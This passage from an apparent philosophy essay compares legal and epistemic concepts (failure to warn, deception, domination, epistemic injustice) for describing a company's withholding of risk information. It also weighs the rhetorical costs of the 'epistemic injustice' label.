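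Failure to warn is the most useful concept for a user who has fallen ill and wants damages, because a court can use it to determine what the company should have done. A regulator comparing advertisements with test results needs the concept of deception. The bystander should start with the risk she never consented to, since publishing the risk estimate would not remove it. Domination is most useful to legislators, who have to decide whether companies should be free to disclose or withhold information as they please.

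The epistemic concepts are useful for other purposes. The distributive account covers knowledge that nobody has produced yet, so a government can use it to decide which hazards to study and in which languages to publish the results. The pharmacologist and the gagged engineer can use the agential account to explain what a company does to them, even if the company harms no customer. Fricker's original concepts are still the right ones when a doctor dismisses a patient's account of her symptoms because she is a woman, or when a society lacks words for a harm because it never listened to the people who suffer it.

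Pluralism does not make every description correct, and Catala stresses that we should check whether a concept covers the area we want to understand. Pluralism also does not settle whether a campaigner should use the term "epistemic injustice" for its force. The term may attract attention that "inadequate warning" would not, and there is nothing wrong with wanting attention for a real danger. But its force comes partly from its association with people like Tom Robinson, and an audience may resent the comparison.

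The label can also make honest disagreement harder. McGlynn observes that when people treat Fricker's theory as a plain description of her examples, questioning the theory can look like denying that the injustices happened. Similarly, someone who doubts that a company's silence is an epistemic injustice may seem to be excusing the silence. The label might also lead a regulator who knows the term mainly from Fricker's book to close a case after finding no prejudice at the company.
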